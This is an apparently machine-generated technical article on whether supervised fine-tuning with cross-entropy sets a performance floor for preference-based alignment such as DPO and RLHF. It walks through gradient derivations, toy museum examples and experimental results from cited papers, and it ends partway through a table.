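# Supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy as a performance floor for preference-based alignment after a few training epochs

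## Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the idea of a floor

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model further to reproduce example answers to prompts. Preference training uses judgements of answers, most often comparisons between a better answer and a worse one. Developers usually run SFT before preference training, and researchers who propose a preference method usually report the SFT model's score as a baseline. Many treat that score as a performance floor, usually on the grounds that a few passes of SFT teach a model what good answers look like, but not how they differ in meaning from bad answers with the same form. Controlled experiments only partly support this, and in some of them SFT alone scores higher than preference training alone.

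### From next-token prediction to comparisons

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, its numerical weights, until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, points out that good prediction alone doesn't make a model helpful, truthful or safe. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, for example, asked GPT-3, a pretrained OpenAI model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments instead of a story.

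SFT deals with this by using demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers worth imitating. Suppose a prompt quotes a museum's notice, "Open daily 10 to 6, Sundays until 4", and asks when the museum closes on Sunday. A demonstration pairs that prompt with the answer "The museum closes at 4 on Sundays." At each token of the answer, the model predicts the next token from the prompt and the correct tokens so far. The cross-entropy loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct next token, so the loss is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, and one pass through all the demonstrations is an epoch.

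A preference pair holds two answers to the same prompt. The chosen answer might be "The museum closes at 4 on Sundays" and the rejected one "The museum closes at 6 on Sundays". A preference loss depends on both answers and falls as the model comes to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the preference loss in most of the experiments below, measures this preference relative to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people choose, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training target as a curated answer in SFT and a ranking in preference training.

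*Value Drifts* (2025) gives two reasons for the custom of running SFT before preference training: more stable training and better overall performance. The order is also practical, because a model must write answers before people can compare them. In the work of Ouyang and colleagues, SFT models wrote most of those answers.

The recipe took its present form at OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built on a 2019 method by Ziegler and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries, then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them and optimised the summariser against it. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended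 the method from summaries to general instructions with InstructGPT. People preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

### What SFT supposedly misses

The museum answers show why one might expect SFT to fall short. A model that writes "6" for "4" misleads the visitor, while one that writes "shuts" for "closes" does no harm, yet each counts as one wrong token when compared with the demonstration. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) objected that maximum-likelihood training, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, "has no distinction between important errors", such as invented facts, and unimportant ones, such as the choice among synonyms. In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*,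 Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that SFT shows a model only good answers and makes no use of negative examples, whereas people learn from both.

The claim is easiest to test where answers are long and mostly alike. In *SEAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to act as software agents, which fix bugs through a series of actions such as opening a file, editing it and running the tests. The full record of actions and results, called a trajectory, averaged nearly 20,000 tokens. They argue that because trajectories look much alike and "only a few critical actions" have much effect on the result, a model trained with SFT learns to produce valid actions without learning which of them decide success.

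To find the decisive actions, Zhang and colleagues gathered 3,168 trajectories on 186 tasks, including 677 successful trajectories. They merged each task's trajectories into a tree wherever the opening steps were the same, and scored each step by the share of paths below it that succeeded. They treated two alternative steps at the same point as a critical pair if their scores differed by more than 0.5. This gave 983 preference pairs, each with a shared history and two possible next actions. They started with a 14-billion-parameter code model that had already been trained with SFT and DPO on general programming data. They then ran SFT on the successful trajectories, followed by DPO on the critical pairs.

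On SWE-Bench-Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks from real software projects, the starting model solved 3.7%. SFT alone raised this to 13.0%, and SFT followed by DPO raised it to 17.7%, which fits the claim. But when Zhang and colleagues trained DPO on whole successful and failed trajectories instead of the critical pairs, the model solved only 5.3%. Comparisons helped when they isolated the action that mattered, so part of the gain came from the search that found those actions.

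Other researchers accept the criticism of SFT but try to improve SFT itself. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) notes that grammar and stock phrases are far more frequent than the tokens that determine meaning. Ordinary SFT weights every token equally, so the easy tokens dominate training before the model has learned the rare ones. *ProFit* (2026) criticizes the use of a single reference answer, because it counts valid paraphrases as errors. In a pilot experiment, three reference answers per prompt gave slight gains on some reasoning tests but no consistent improvement. *ProFit* instead proposes training only on selected tokens.

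These diagnoses lead to different predictions. If easy tokens crowd out important ones, then training for more epochs, or giving the important tokens more weight, should help without any comparisons. If the trouble is the lack of negative examples, as Huang and colleagues hold, then training on good answers for more epochs will not supply them. A gain from preference training is consistent with both accounts, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

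It is also unclear whether comparisons teach a model new distinctions. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), preference training on a fixed set of pairs mostly shifts probability among answers the model could already produce. It can improve the ranking of those answers without correcting the errors that appear only when the model continues from its own text.

The boundary between form and meaning is uncertain. Ziheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligner*, define form as whatever careful prompting could in principle bring out of a model. They call the formatting a model learns in instruction-following more superficial than preferences about safety, but they provisionally count both as form. In their experiments, an add-on with about 5,000 trainable parameters did roughly as well as LoRA, which trains small added matrices (here about 4 million parameters) and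 freezes the original weights. This held for SFT on instructions and for DPO on safety comparisons. If such a small change is enough for both, preference training may not change the model more deeply than SFT does.

### Two meanings of "floor"

"Floor" can mean the starting point for preference training, the SFT model whose performance the result should not fall below. It can also mean the lowest score among the methods compared. In Zhang and colleagues' results, SFT was the starting point for the best model but did not have the lowest score among the trained models. DPO without the SFT stage solved 10.7% of the tasks, while SFT alone solved 13.0%. The gap is about seven tasks in 300, small enough to be chance, but the result does not support the idea that SFT should score lowest.

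DPO does not guarantee that a model will end up at least as good as it started. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove this with a small example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. A prompt has three possible answers, worth 2, 3 and 1, and the model starts by giving each the same probability. The model has a single adjustable parameter, which can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third answers. The first usually wins, so DPO raises its probability and thereby lowers that of the second, the best of the three. The average value of the model's answers falls even though the preferences are free of error and unlimited in number. Real models have billions of parameters but vastly more possible answers, so they too cannot adjust every answer's probability independently.

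In the same setting, Gopalan and colleagues show that two-stage RLHF cannot lower the average reward, because it maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and leaving the model unchanged incurs no penalty. This guarantee applies to the true reward, but in practice developers have only a reward model's estimate. Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimisation against the reward model improved summaries, but with heavier optimisation people liked them less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement.

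Minimizing the SFT and DPO losses does not lead to comparable end points. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) considers a prompt with three possible answers and a single pair that ranks the first above the second. Perfect SFT puts all probability on the first answer. A DPO loss of zero requires only that the second become vanishingly unlikely relative to the first, so the third, which is absent from the data, can take any share of the remaining probability. Whether the DPO model beats the SFT model then depends on how good the third answer is.

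How SFT scores against preference training varies between experiments. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction-following and school mathematics. With fewer than 1,000 annotated examples, SFT alone did best. DPO applied directly to a pretrained model did poorly in mathematics, where that model often gave only a word or phrase with no working. Using less than a tenth of the examples for SFT before DPO largely fixed this. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) reports results for GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, trained to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46% and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. These figures come from single runs, which cannot establish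 differences so small. Even for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose their largest SFT model as the baseline because its performance was "near the middle of the pack". It beat plain GPT-3 and lost to the models trained on preferences.

### Epochs, examples and compute

"A few epochs" is a weak description of how much training a model has had, because datasets differ in size. Stiennon and colleagues ran SFT for one epoch on about 117,000 summaries, while Ouyang and colleagues ran it for sixteen epochs on about 13,000 prompts. Counting repeats, the second model saw fewer than twice as many examples as the first. Training can also remain useful after the loss stops improving. In Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, the loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first epoch, while human ratings of the answers kept rising.

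Feng and Yang compared repeating a small set of examples with training on a larger, more varied set. In about fifteen minutes of training, two epochs on 283,000 question pairs gave 86.8% accuracy, while ten epochs on a tenth of the data gave 83.3%. The run on the larger set processed twice as many examples. When they matched that number by training for twenty epochs on the small set, which took half an hour, accuracy still reached only about 83.9%. A low SFT score on this task could therefore be due to too little data rather than the loss.

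The number of annotated examples is a separate budget, and the two kinds of annotation differ in price. Raghavendra and colleagues trained for two epochs per stage and varied how they divided a fixed number of examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. Beyond the smallest budgets, a larger share of pairs usually did better. On three of their four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. When they used GPT-4o to produce mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. Human labelers can also produce several comparisons at once by ranking answers. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons.

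SFT and preference training can differ greatly in compute. For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for the reinforcement learning that followed, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second.) The preference stage therefore used about twelve times as much compute as the SFT stage that served as its baseline.

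The floor idea comes largely from the 2020 summarisation result, which mixes all of these. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid labour. The SFT baseline was trained on summaries that Reddit users had written for their own purposes, and it imitated them well. 20% of its summaries earned the top overall rating, compared with 23% of the users' own and 45% of the preference-trained model's. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have used a similar amount of labeller time to collect high-quality demonstrations, which was too expensive for them. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of learning from comparisons from the effect of better human work.

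## How cross-entropy scores a wrong answer

At each position in a demonstration, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token, regardless of how the model divides the remaining probability among other tokens. The complaint that SFT misses differences of meaning starts from this fact. But training follows the gradient of the loss, and the gradient does depend on the other tokens.

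### The loss and its gradient

Write x for the prompt and y₁ to y_T for the T tokens of the demonstrated answer. The SFT loss is the average cross-entropy over those tokens:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model computes these probabilities from logits, which are scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. It exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, so p(k) = exp z(k) / Σ exp z(j), where z(k) is the logit of token k. If the correct token is c, the loss at that position is

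−log p(c) = −z(c) + log Σ exp z(j)

To find the gradient, differentiate both terms with respect to z(k). The term −z(c) gives −1 for the correct token and 0 for any other. The log of the sum gives exp z(k) / Σ exp z(j), which is p(k) again. The gradient is therefore

p(k) − q(k)

where the target q(k) is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other, a "one-hot" target. Training moves each logit against its gradient. The correct token's logit rises in proportion to 1 − p(c), and every other logit falls in proportion to that token's own probability.

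### Two models with the same loss

Suppose the text so far is "The museum is" and the demonstration continues with "closed". Models A and B assign probabilities to the same four possible next words. Their probabilities are identical, except that model B swaps those of "shut" and "open".

| Next word | Model A: probability | Model A: gradient | Model B: probability | Model B: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
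| closed | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| shut | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| open | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| purple | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

Both models have a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.693, yet model A conveys the right meaning 90% of the time and model B only 55%. In model A, training pushes the synonym "shut" down eight times as hard as "open" or "purple". It pushes those two down equally, even though "open" would send a visitor to a locked door and "purple" is obviously wrong.

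The updates help more than you would expect from the loss values. If one training step changes each logit by exactly the size of its gradient, "closed" rises to 0.69 in both models. Model A then conveys the right meaning 92% of the time. This is only a small gain, because most of the added probability came from "shut", which means the same thing. Model B improves from 55% to 73%, because most of its added probability came from "open". The correction is larger when the model makes serious mistakes more often.

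In an example from *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026), a language model assigned "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each after the words "practice the following sun". The training text continued with "safety", so the gradient at that position pushed "protection" down as if it were an error. But after 50,000 steps of ordinary next-token training, the synonym "protection" had risen to 38.6% in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, while "safety" had risen only to 34.0%.

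This can happen because training changes shared parameters and cannot adjust each logit separately. In a typical model, a word's logit is the dot product of that word's vector and a vector the network computes from the context. Changing the context vector to raise one word's logit also tends to raise the logits of words with similar vectors. The synonym may also appear in other passages of the training text. Sharing parameters can also do harm. "Open" and "closed" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors may be similar, and training on one may raise the logit of the other.

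### One decisive token among many

A 20-token answer might have 19 routine tokens, each with probability 0.95, and one token that decides whether the answer is right. If the decisive token has probability 0.5, the mean loss is 0.083. If its probability drops to 0.3, the mean loss rises only to 0.109. Lowering the probability of each routine token from 0.95 to about 0.925 would raise the mean loss just as much but would hardly affect whether the answer is right. In a 20,000-token record, about the length of the software-agent trajectories in *SEAlign*, a drop from 0.5 to 0.3 at one token would add less than 0.00003 to the mean loss.

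The mean loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned what matters, but this doesn't imply that training neglects the decisive token. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* argues that training does neglect it, and expresses the dominance of easy tokens as an inequality in which the average gradient is much larger on easy tokens than on hard ones.

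The gradient formula gives the opposite ordering at the level of logits. It pushes up the logit of a routine token with probability 0.95 by 0.05, and that of the decisive token by 0.5, ten times as much. The routine tokens can still outweigh the decisive one together, because 19 pushes of 0.05 add up to 0.95. But these pushes shrink as the model learns the routine tokens, and they total only 0.19 once each token reaches a probability of 0.99. Dilution can therefore slow the learning of a decisive token, especially early on, but the loss partly corrects for it.

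### Whether cross-entropy penalises unwanted answers

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) make the stronger claim in *ORPO* that cross-entropy gives "no direct penalty or compensation for the logits of non-answer tokens". Their reason is that every term with q(k) = 0 vanishes from the loss at each position, −Σ q(k) log p(k).

Cross-entropy does penalise the logits of wrong tokens, even though their terms vanish from the loss, because p(c) has every logit in its denominator. Raising any wrong token's logit lowers p(c) and so raises the loss. This penalty is proportional to the token's probability. It doesn't depend on how bad the token is, and a single demonstration contains no information about that. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier technique, unlikelihood training, that does make this distinction by penalising high probability on a chosen set of unwanted tokens, such as words the model has just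 used.

Training can make a wrong answer more likely even while it lowers the probability of the wrong token. Suppose a model trains only on the answer "The museum closes at 4 on Sundays". Training raises the probability of the opening, "The museum closes at", from 0.2 to 0.6. At the next position, it raises "4" from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers "6" from 0.3 to 0.2. The probability of writing the opening followed by "4" therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.42, while the probability of writing it followed by "6" doubles from 0.06 to 0.12. The right answer was 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one before training and is 3.5 times as likely after.

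Hong and colleagues trained a small model on chosen answers alone and saw rejected answers become more probable, which they attributed to the missing penalty. The museum arithmetic produces the same pattern with the penalty in place. Their remedy, a second loss term that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers, doesn't depend on their explanation. It adds information about which answer is worse that SFT on the chosen answer alone lacks.

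### Three faults in maximum likelihood

*EMO* (Ren, Wu and Zhu, 2023) had earlier criticized maximum-likelihood training more broadly, for three faults. One, "negative diversity ignorance", is that the loss treats every token except the observed one as equally incorrect, so training lowers the probability of synonyms along with that of nonsense. This happens to "shut" in model A.

Another is "recall-prioritization". Recall here means that whatever is likely in human text is also likely under the model, and precision means that whatever is unlikely in human text is also unlikely under the model. Cross-entropy enforces recall strictly, because a model that gives almost no probability to a valid continuation incurs a huge loss when that continuation appears. It penalizes lapses of precision only lightly. If a model matched human text perfectly except for putting 10% of its probability on nonsense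 at every step, its loss would be only 0.105 higher per token. Cross-entropy therefore discourages low-quality tokens, but weakly. Ren and colleagues go too far when they write that the loss does not explicitly discourage them, since their own gradient formula shows it lowering all of them.

The remaining fault, "train-test mismatch", makes weak precision harmful. Training averages the loss over human-written text, but people judge the model's own output. The model with a 10% chance of nonsense at each token has only a 12% chance of avoiding it over 20 sampled tokens.

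Ren and colleagues address these faults by adding a term based on the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. When there is one correct token, this is the sum of each token's probability times its distance from the correct token. They measure distance by the angle between the tokens' vectors in a pretrained model. Suppose "shut" is at distance 0.1 from "closed", "open" at 0.5 and "purple" at 0.9. On the new term, model A scores 0.11 and model B 0.25, although cross-entropy scores them equally.

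That result depends on the distances. If "open" were also at 0.1, because it appears in the same contexts as "closed", the two models would score the same again. Vector distance may therefore fail to separate opposites, and wrong answers often confuse them. Ren and colleagues nevertheless report that their method raised scores on MAUVE, which measures how close generated text is to human text, by 6.2 points on average. Light fine-tuning on 25,000 sentences also improved results on eight language-understanding datasets by an average of 4 points.

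### Softening the target

Since the gradient is p(k) − q(k), changing the target q can also change what a model learns. Label smoothing, an old technique, takes a little of the target probability from the correct token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary, so "purple" gets as much as "shut". Several researchers in 2026 tried to choose the alternatives more carefully.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shows that many existing variants of SFT are special cases of training on a mix of the one-hot target and a distribution over alternatives. For example, giving a token a lower weight in the loss has the same effect as mixing its one-hot target with the model's current probabilities. With a weight of 0.5, model A's target becomes 0.75 for "closed", 0.2 for "shut" and 0.025 each for "open" and "purple". Training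 still pushes "shut" down eight times as hard as "open", though it pushes both half as hard as it would at full weight. Token weighting can therefore reduce dilution, but it cannot treat a synonym differently from an error at the same position.

Xie and colleagues' own method, TARGET-SFT, weights the observed token in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. The rest of the target blends the model's own distribution with that of a teacher, usually the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model. They trained for one epoch in ten combinations of model and dataset, four of which are shown in the table, and TARGET-SFT had the highest average accuracy in all ten. Weighted SFT multiplies each token's loss by its current probability, and distillation mixes the teacher's distribution with the one-hot target in fixed proportions.

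| Model and subject | Untrained | SFT | Weighted SFT | Distillation | TARGET-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 14.26 | 12.99 | 24.20 | 17.81 | 26.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 14.92 | 16.72 | 32.94 | 30.83 | 38.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 22.55 | 47.41 | 38.60 | 41.86 | 47.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 48.48 | 40.36 | 47.42 | 50.18 | 52.72 |

In mathematics, plain SFT barely improved the small models or made them worse, so the one-hot target looks like a serious handicap there. In medicine, however, plain SFT of Llama-3.1-8B beat weighted SFT by almost nine points and came within 0.32 of TARGET-SFT. Xie and colleagues suggest that strict imitation works better when the demonstrations are closer to the desired answers. Part of TARGET-SFT's advantage comes from its teacher, which has already had further training, but not all of it, because distillation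 used the same teacher and scored lower.

*SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does not use a teacher. Its target gives the demonstrated token at least a minimum probability and otherwise stays as close as possible to the model's predictions before fine-tuning. With a minimum of 0.7, model A's target is 0.7 for "closed", 0.24 for "shut" and 0.03 each for "open" and "purple". This preserves the synonym "shut", but for model B the same rule keeps "open" at 0.24. A soft target of this kind therefore preserves the model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

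The SoFT experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, trained on 36,000 worked answers from stronger models, divided equally among mathematics, code, science and general questions. Scores are geometric means across eight benchmarks. Plain SFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 62.91 to 59.46, while SoFT raised it to 65.88. A rival method that selects among training signals without softening the target reached 64.64 at this size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 50.76 to 53.46 with plain SFT and to 54.17 with SoFT, so plain SFT achieved most of the gain.

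Jing and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the smaller model towards the demonstrated tokens. SoFT closed 7.2% of the gap between the initial probabilities and certainty, the least of the seven methods compared, but scored highest. The method that closed the most, 41.2%, scored 49.40, below the untrained model. Fitting demonstrations more closely evidently doesn't always improve performance. But SoFT seems to help by reducing forgetting, which isn't evidence that the model learned new distinctions of meaning.

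### Rewarding synonyms directly

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, instead define the loss as the negative log of the total probability of the observed word and its synonyms in that context. If those words are "closed" and "shut", model A has a loss of 0.105 and model B a loss of 0.598. With this loss, training raises the probability of "shut" along with that of "closed", and lowers only the probabilities of "open" and "purple".

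They applied this to nouns, verbs and adjectives. They trained nine models, with one to eight billion parameters, for five epochs on about two million tokens of web text. To find synonyms, they took the model's 100 most likely words at each position and filtered them, either by vector similarity or with an instruction-tuned model. They then measured how well the similarity between the models' internal representations of sentences correlated with human judgements of the sentences' similarity. On one corpus, with synonyms filtered by vector similarity, the correlation (times 100) was between 0.45 and 4.3 points higher than after ordinary next-token training.

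Several control runs help explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the synonyms with random words, scores fell, so the meaning of the words mattered. When they gave content words five times the usual weight, the models predicted those words better but matched human similarity judgements less well. Ordinary training on text with synonyms swapped in also scored lower than the synonym loss. They describe this method as the best-performing version of the approach in *Beyond Tokens* (2026), an earlier paper that trained models to predict synonyms and broader terms.

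Other results weaken the case. Applying the synonym loss to one word per passage worked about as well as applying it to every word, which suggests that the loss changes the representations in a general way more than it teaches the model about individual words. The synonym-trained models did no better than ordinary ones on commonsense questions, and their gain disappeared after a further round of training to improve sentence representations. After that round, the smallest Llama model scored 80.52 with synonym training, 80.48 without it, and 80.39 with random synonyms.

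Zheng and Shani built a fixed vocabulary of 9,061 groups of related words, so that "safety", "protection" and "security" can share credit. Across nine models, their training gave a word's synonyms 2.2 to 3.1 times the probability they got from ordinary next-token training. Models trained this way also scored 0.54 to 1.90 points higher on science questions. But scores were comparable when the extra weight went to the observed word alone. The improvement may therefore come from the extra weight on meaningful words, with the synonyms contributing little. Neither experiment measured whether people preferred the models' answers.

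### What unlimited data would teach

All the museum calculations so far use one demonstration, which makes cross-entropy look worse than it is. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) considers a German phrase, "Ich fange an", that appears in training data with two translations, "I will begin" and "I will start". Training on each example lowers the probability of the other's verb. The two effects cancel when the model gives each verb a probability of one half.

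The same happens in the museum example. Suppose that across many notices about closed museums, 55% of writers choose "closed" and 45% choose "shut". The average gradient for each word is then its probability minus its frequency. For "shut" in model A this is 0.40 − 0.45, which is negative, so training on all the notices raises the probability of "shut", even though a single notice that says "closed" lowers it. The average losses now differ too, at 0.79 for model A and 1.73 for model B, so cross-entropy strongly favours the model with the right meaning, even though no one labelled "open" as wrong.

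The general result follows from an identity in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026). Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the target distribution, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero exactly when the model matches the target. With unlimited data, enough capacity and training that reaches the minimum, the model reproduces the true distribution of continuations in every context. That distribution contains every distinction that writers make, including the one between an open museum and a closed one. The minimum loss need not be zero, however. With two equally common translations it is 0.693, which is also the loss of both museum models on a single example, so this number alone cannot show whether a model is flawed or perfect.

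*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* argues that scale alone will not close the gap. Some of its reasons, such as easy tokens crowding out hard ones, concern training that stops before the minimum, so they don't contradict the result. A more serious objection is that the demonstrations may differ from what people want. If one writer in twenty mistakenly puts "open", a perfect SFT model will do so 5% of the time. More demonstrations of the same kind would not correct this, though removing the bad ones or labelling them as worse might.

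When demonstrators get the meaning right, SFT is limited by finite data and training. An SFT dataset often has only one answer to a prompt, and the loss on that answer is lowest when the model gives its exact wording a probability of one. Repeated epochs push the model towards this, and push the probability of "shut" towards zero, unless similar prompts with other wordings counteract the push. This may be why Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first epoch while human ratings kept improving. A model that settles on one good wording predicts other people's wordings less well, but its own answers can still improve.

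## What the first few epochs of supervised fine-tuning change

An epoch of SFT changes the probability of many answers besides the demonstrated ones. Early in training, worse answers to the same prompts tend to become more likely too, and later most of them become less likely. More epochs on the same demonstrations can raise a model's score a little, but they narrow the range of answers it gives, which can limit what later training achieves.

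### How learning one answer changes another

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) work out how one small training step on one example changes the model's predictions in a different context. The result is a product:

change in log-probabilities ≈ −η × A × K × G

G is the gradient p(k) − q(k) at the position where the model trains, and the learning rate η sets the step size. K measures how similar the two contexts are for the model. It is large when a parameter change that moves the logits in one context also moves them in the other. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability and keeps the probabilities summing to one. For a whole answer, the effects of its tokens add up.

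Suppose the demonstration is "The museum closes at 4 on Sundays", and after "closes at 4" the model gives "on" a probability of 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over many words. The gradient for "on" is −0.7. With η and K both equal to 1, its logit rises by 0.7 and its probability rises to 0.46. If K is 0.5 between this context and "closes at 6", the logit of "on" after "closes at 6" rises by 0.35, and its probability goes from 0.3 to 0.38. Training has made the rest of the wrong answer, the one with "6", more likely without showing it to the model. K depends on what the model treats as similar, so a false answer in the same form can gain more than a true answer in different words.

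The formula covers a single step, and K changes during training. Ren and Sutherland argue that K changes slowly in fine-tuning, but they acknowledge that treating it as constant may be too strong an assumption for language models.

### Worse answers rise, then fall

To test the account, they ran SFT on the chosen answers from 5,000 preference pairs, separately for two datasets: HH-RLHF, which contains human comparisons of an assistant's replies, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the answers. The models had between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. After every 100 training examples, they measured the log-probability of many kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts.

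The chosen answers became more likely throughout fine-tuning. The rejected answers became more likely at first and then less likely, as did paraphrases, answers to unseen questions and even unrelated English sentences. Scrambled words became less likely from the start. Chosen answers from the training set kept becoming more likely even when paired with the wrong prompt, which Ren and Sutherland offer as one explanation of why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with facts from another.

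In the museum example, early training doubled the wrong answer's probability from 0.06 to 0.12. If further training raises the probability of the opening from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers that of "6" from 0.2 to 0.05, the wrong answer's probability drops to 0.045, below where it began. The probabilities of routine tokens can rise little further as they approach 1, but the probability of the decisive token can keep falling.

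SFT on chosen answers also taught the models some of what distinguishes those answers from rejected ones. Paraphrases of the chosen answers lost probability more slowly than the models' own original answers, but paraphrases of the rejected answers did not. The pattern reversed when Ren and Sutherland trained on the rejected answers instead.

They also found weak evidence that SFT favours form over meaning. Rewrites that kept a sentence's format but changed its meaning usually had a higher probability than rewrites that kept the meaning and changed the words. However, the second kind came from a prompt to use different words "as much as possible", which encourages unusual ones. The comparison is also between levels of probability, not changes during SFT, so the difference may have existed before SFT.

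Two models trained for two epochs provide better evidence. One was trained only on chosen answers and the other on both chosen and rejected answers. ChatGPT and Claude, acting as judges, each preferred the second model's answers 47% of the time, so treating every rejected answer as a good example did little harm. However, the rejected answers in these datasets are mostly reasonable, so the result may reflect the small quality gap between chosen and rejected answers as much as it reflects SFT.

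### The ORPO pilot

Hong and colleagues saw only the early rise in the pilot experiment they used to motivate ORPO. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model from 2022, on only the chosen answers of HH-RLHF and tracked the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers. The two rose together and stayed close, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the chosen ones. In Ren and Sutherland's longer runs on the same dataset, the log-probabilities of rejected answers later fell, so the pilot may have captured only the first phase.

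The joint rise can happen in any network that shares parameters between contexts, and it also appeared in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. But OPT-350M is small and old, and we can't infer from it how far apart the two kinds of answer would end up in a current model, whose pretraining may already separate them well. The pilot also measured the probability of fixed texts instead of judging what the model wrote. A log-probability of −100 is a chance of about one in 10⁴³, so a model would practically never produce such an answer word for word, whether people had chosen it or rejected it.

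### More epochs on the same demonstrations

Training beyond the first epoch may do little to raise the SFT floor. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), Chen, Deng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for three epochs on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues written by an OpenAI model. The second and third epochs improved the average score on six tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics by no more than 1%.

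SPIN starts from a model with one epoch of SFT. It treats each demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer to the same prompt as the rejected one, then trains with a loss much like DPO's. Using 50,000 of the same prompts, the first round raised the average score from 58.14 to 60.80, with gains of more than 10 points in school mathematics and more than 5 in truthfulness. Further rounds, with new answers from the model, raised it to 63.16. Extra SFT epochs had evidently not extracted everything useful from the demonstrations, even though the SFT and SPIN losses are both lowest when the model reproduces the demonstrations' distribution.

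SPIN also levelled off when Chen and colleagues repeated its data. Most of the first round's gain came within two epochs, and more epochs on the same pairs never reached the second round's score. The low return from repeating data is therefore not limited to cross-entropy.

Aphale and Liu (2026) ran a more controlled test in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They trained two code models on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions, using a constant learning rate and varying only the number of epochs. Each figure is the average of three runs. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program written by the model passes all its tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.693 when two tokens share it equally. The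 pass@10 columns show the best score during a later stage of reinforcement learning (RL).

| SFT epochs | Qwen 3B: entropy | Qwen 3B: pass@1 | Qwen 3B: best pass@10 in RL | DeepSeek 6.7B: entropy | DeepSeek 6.7B: pass@1 | DeepSeek 6.7B: best pass@10 in RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 |
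| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | – | – | – |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 |
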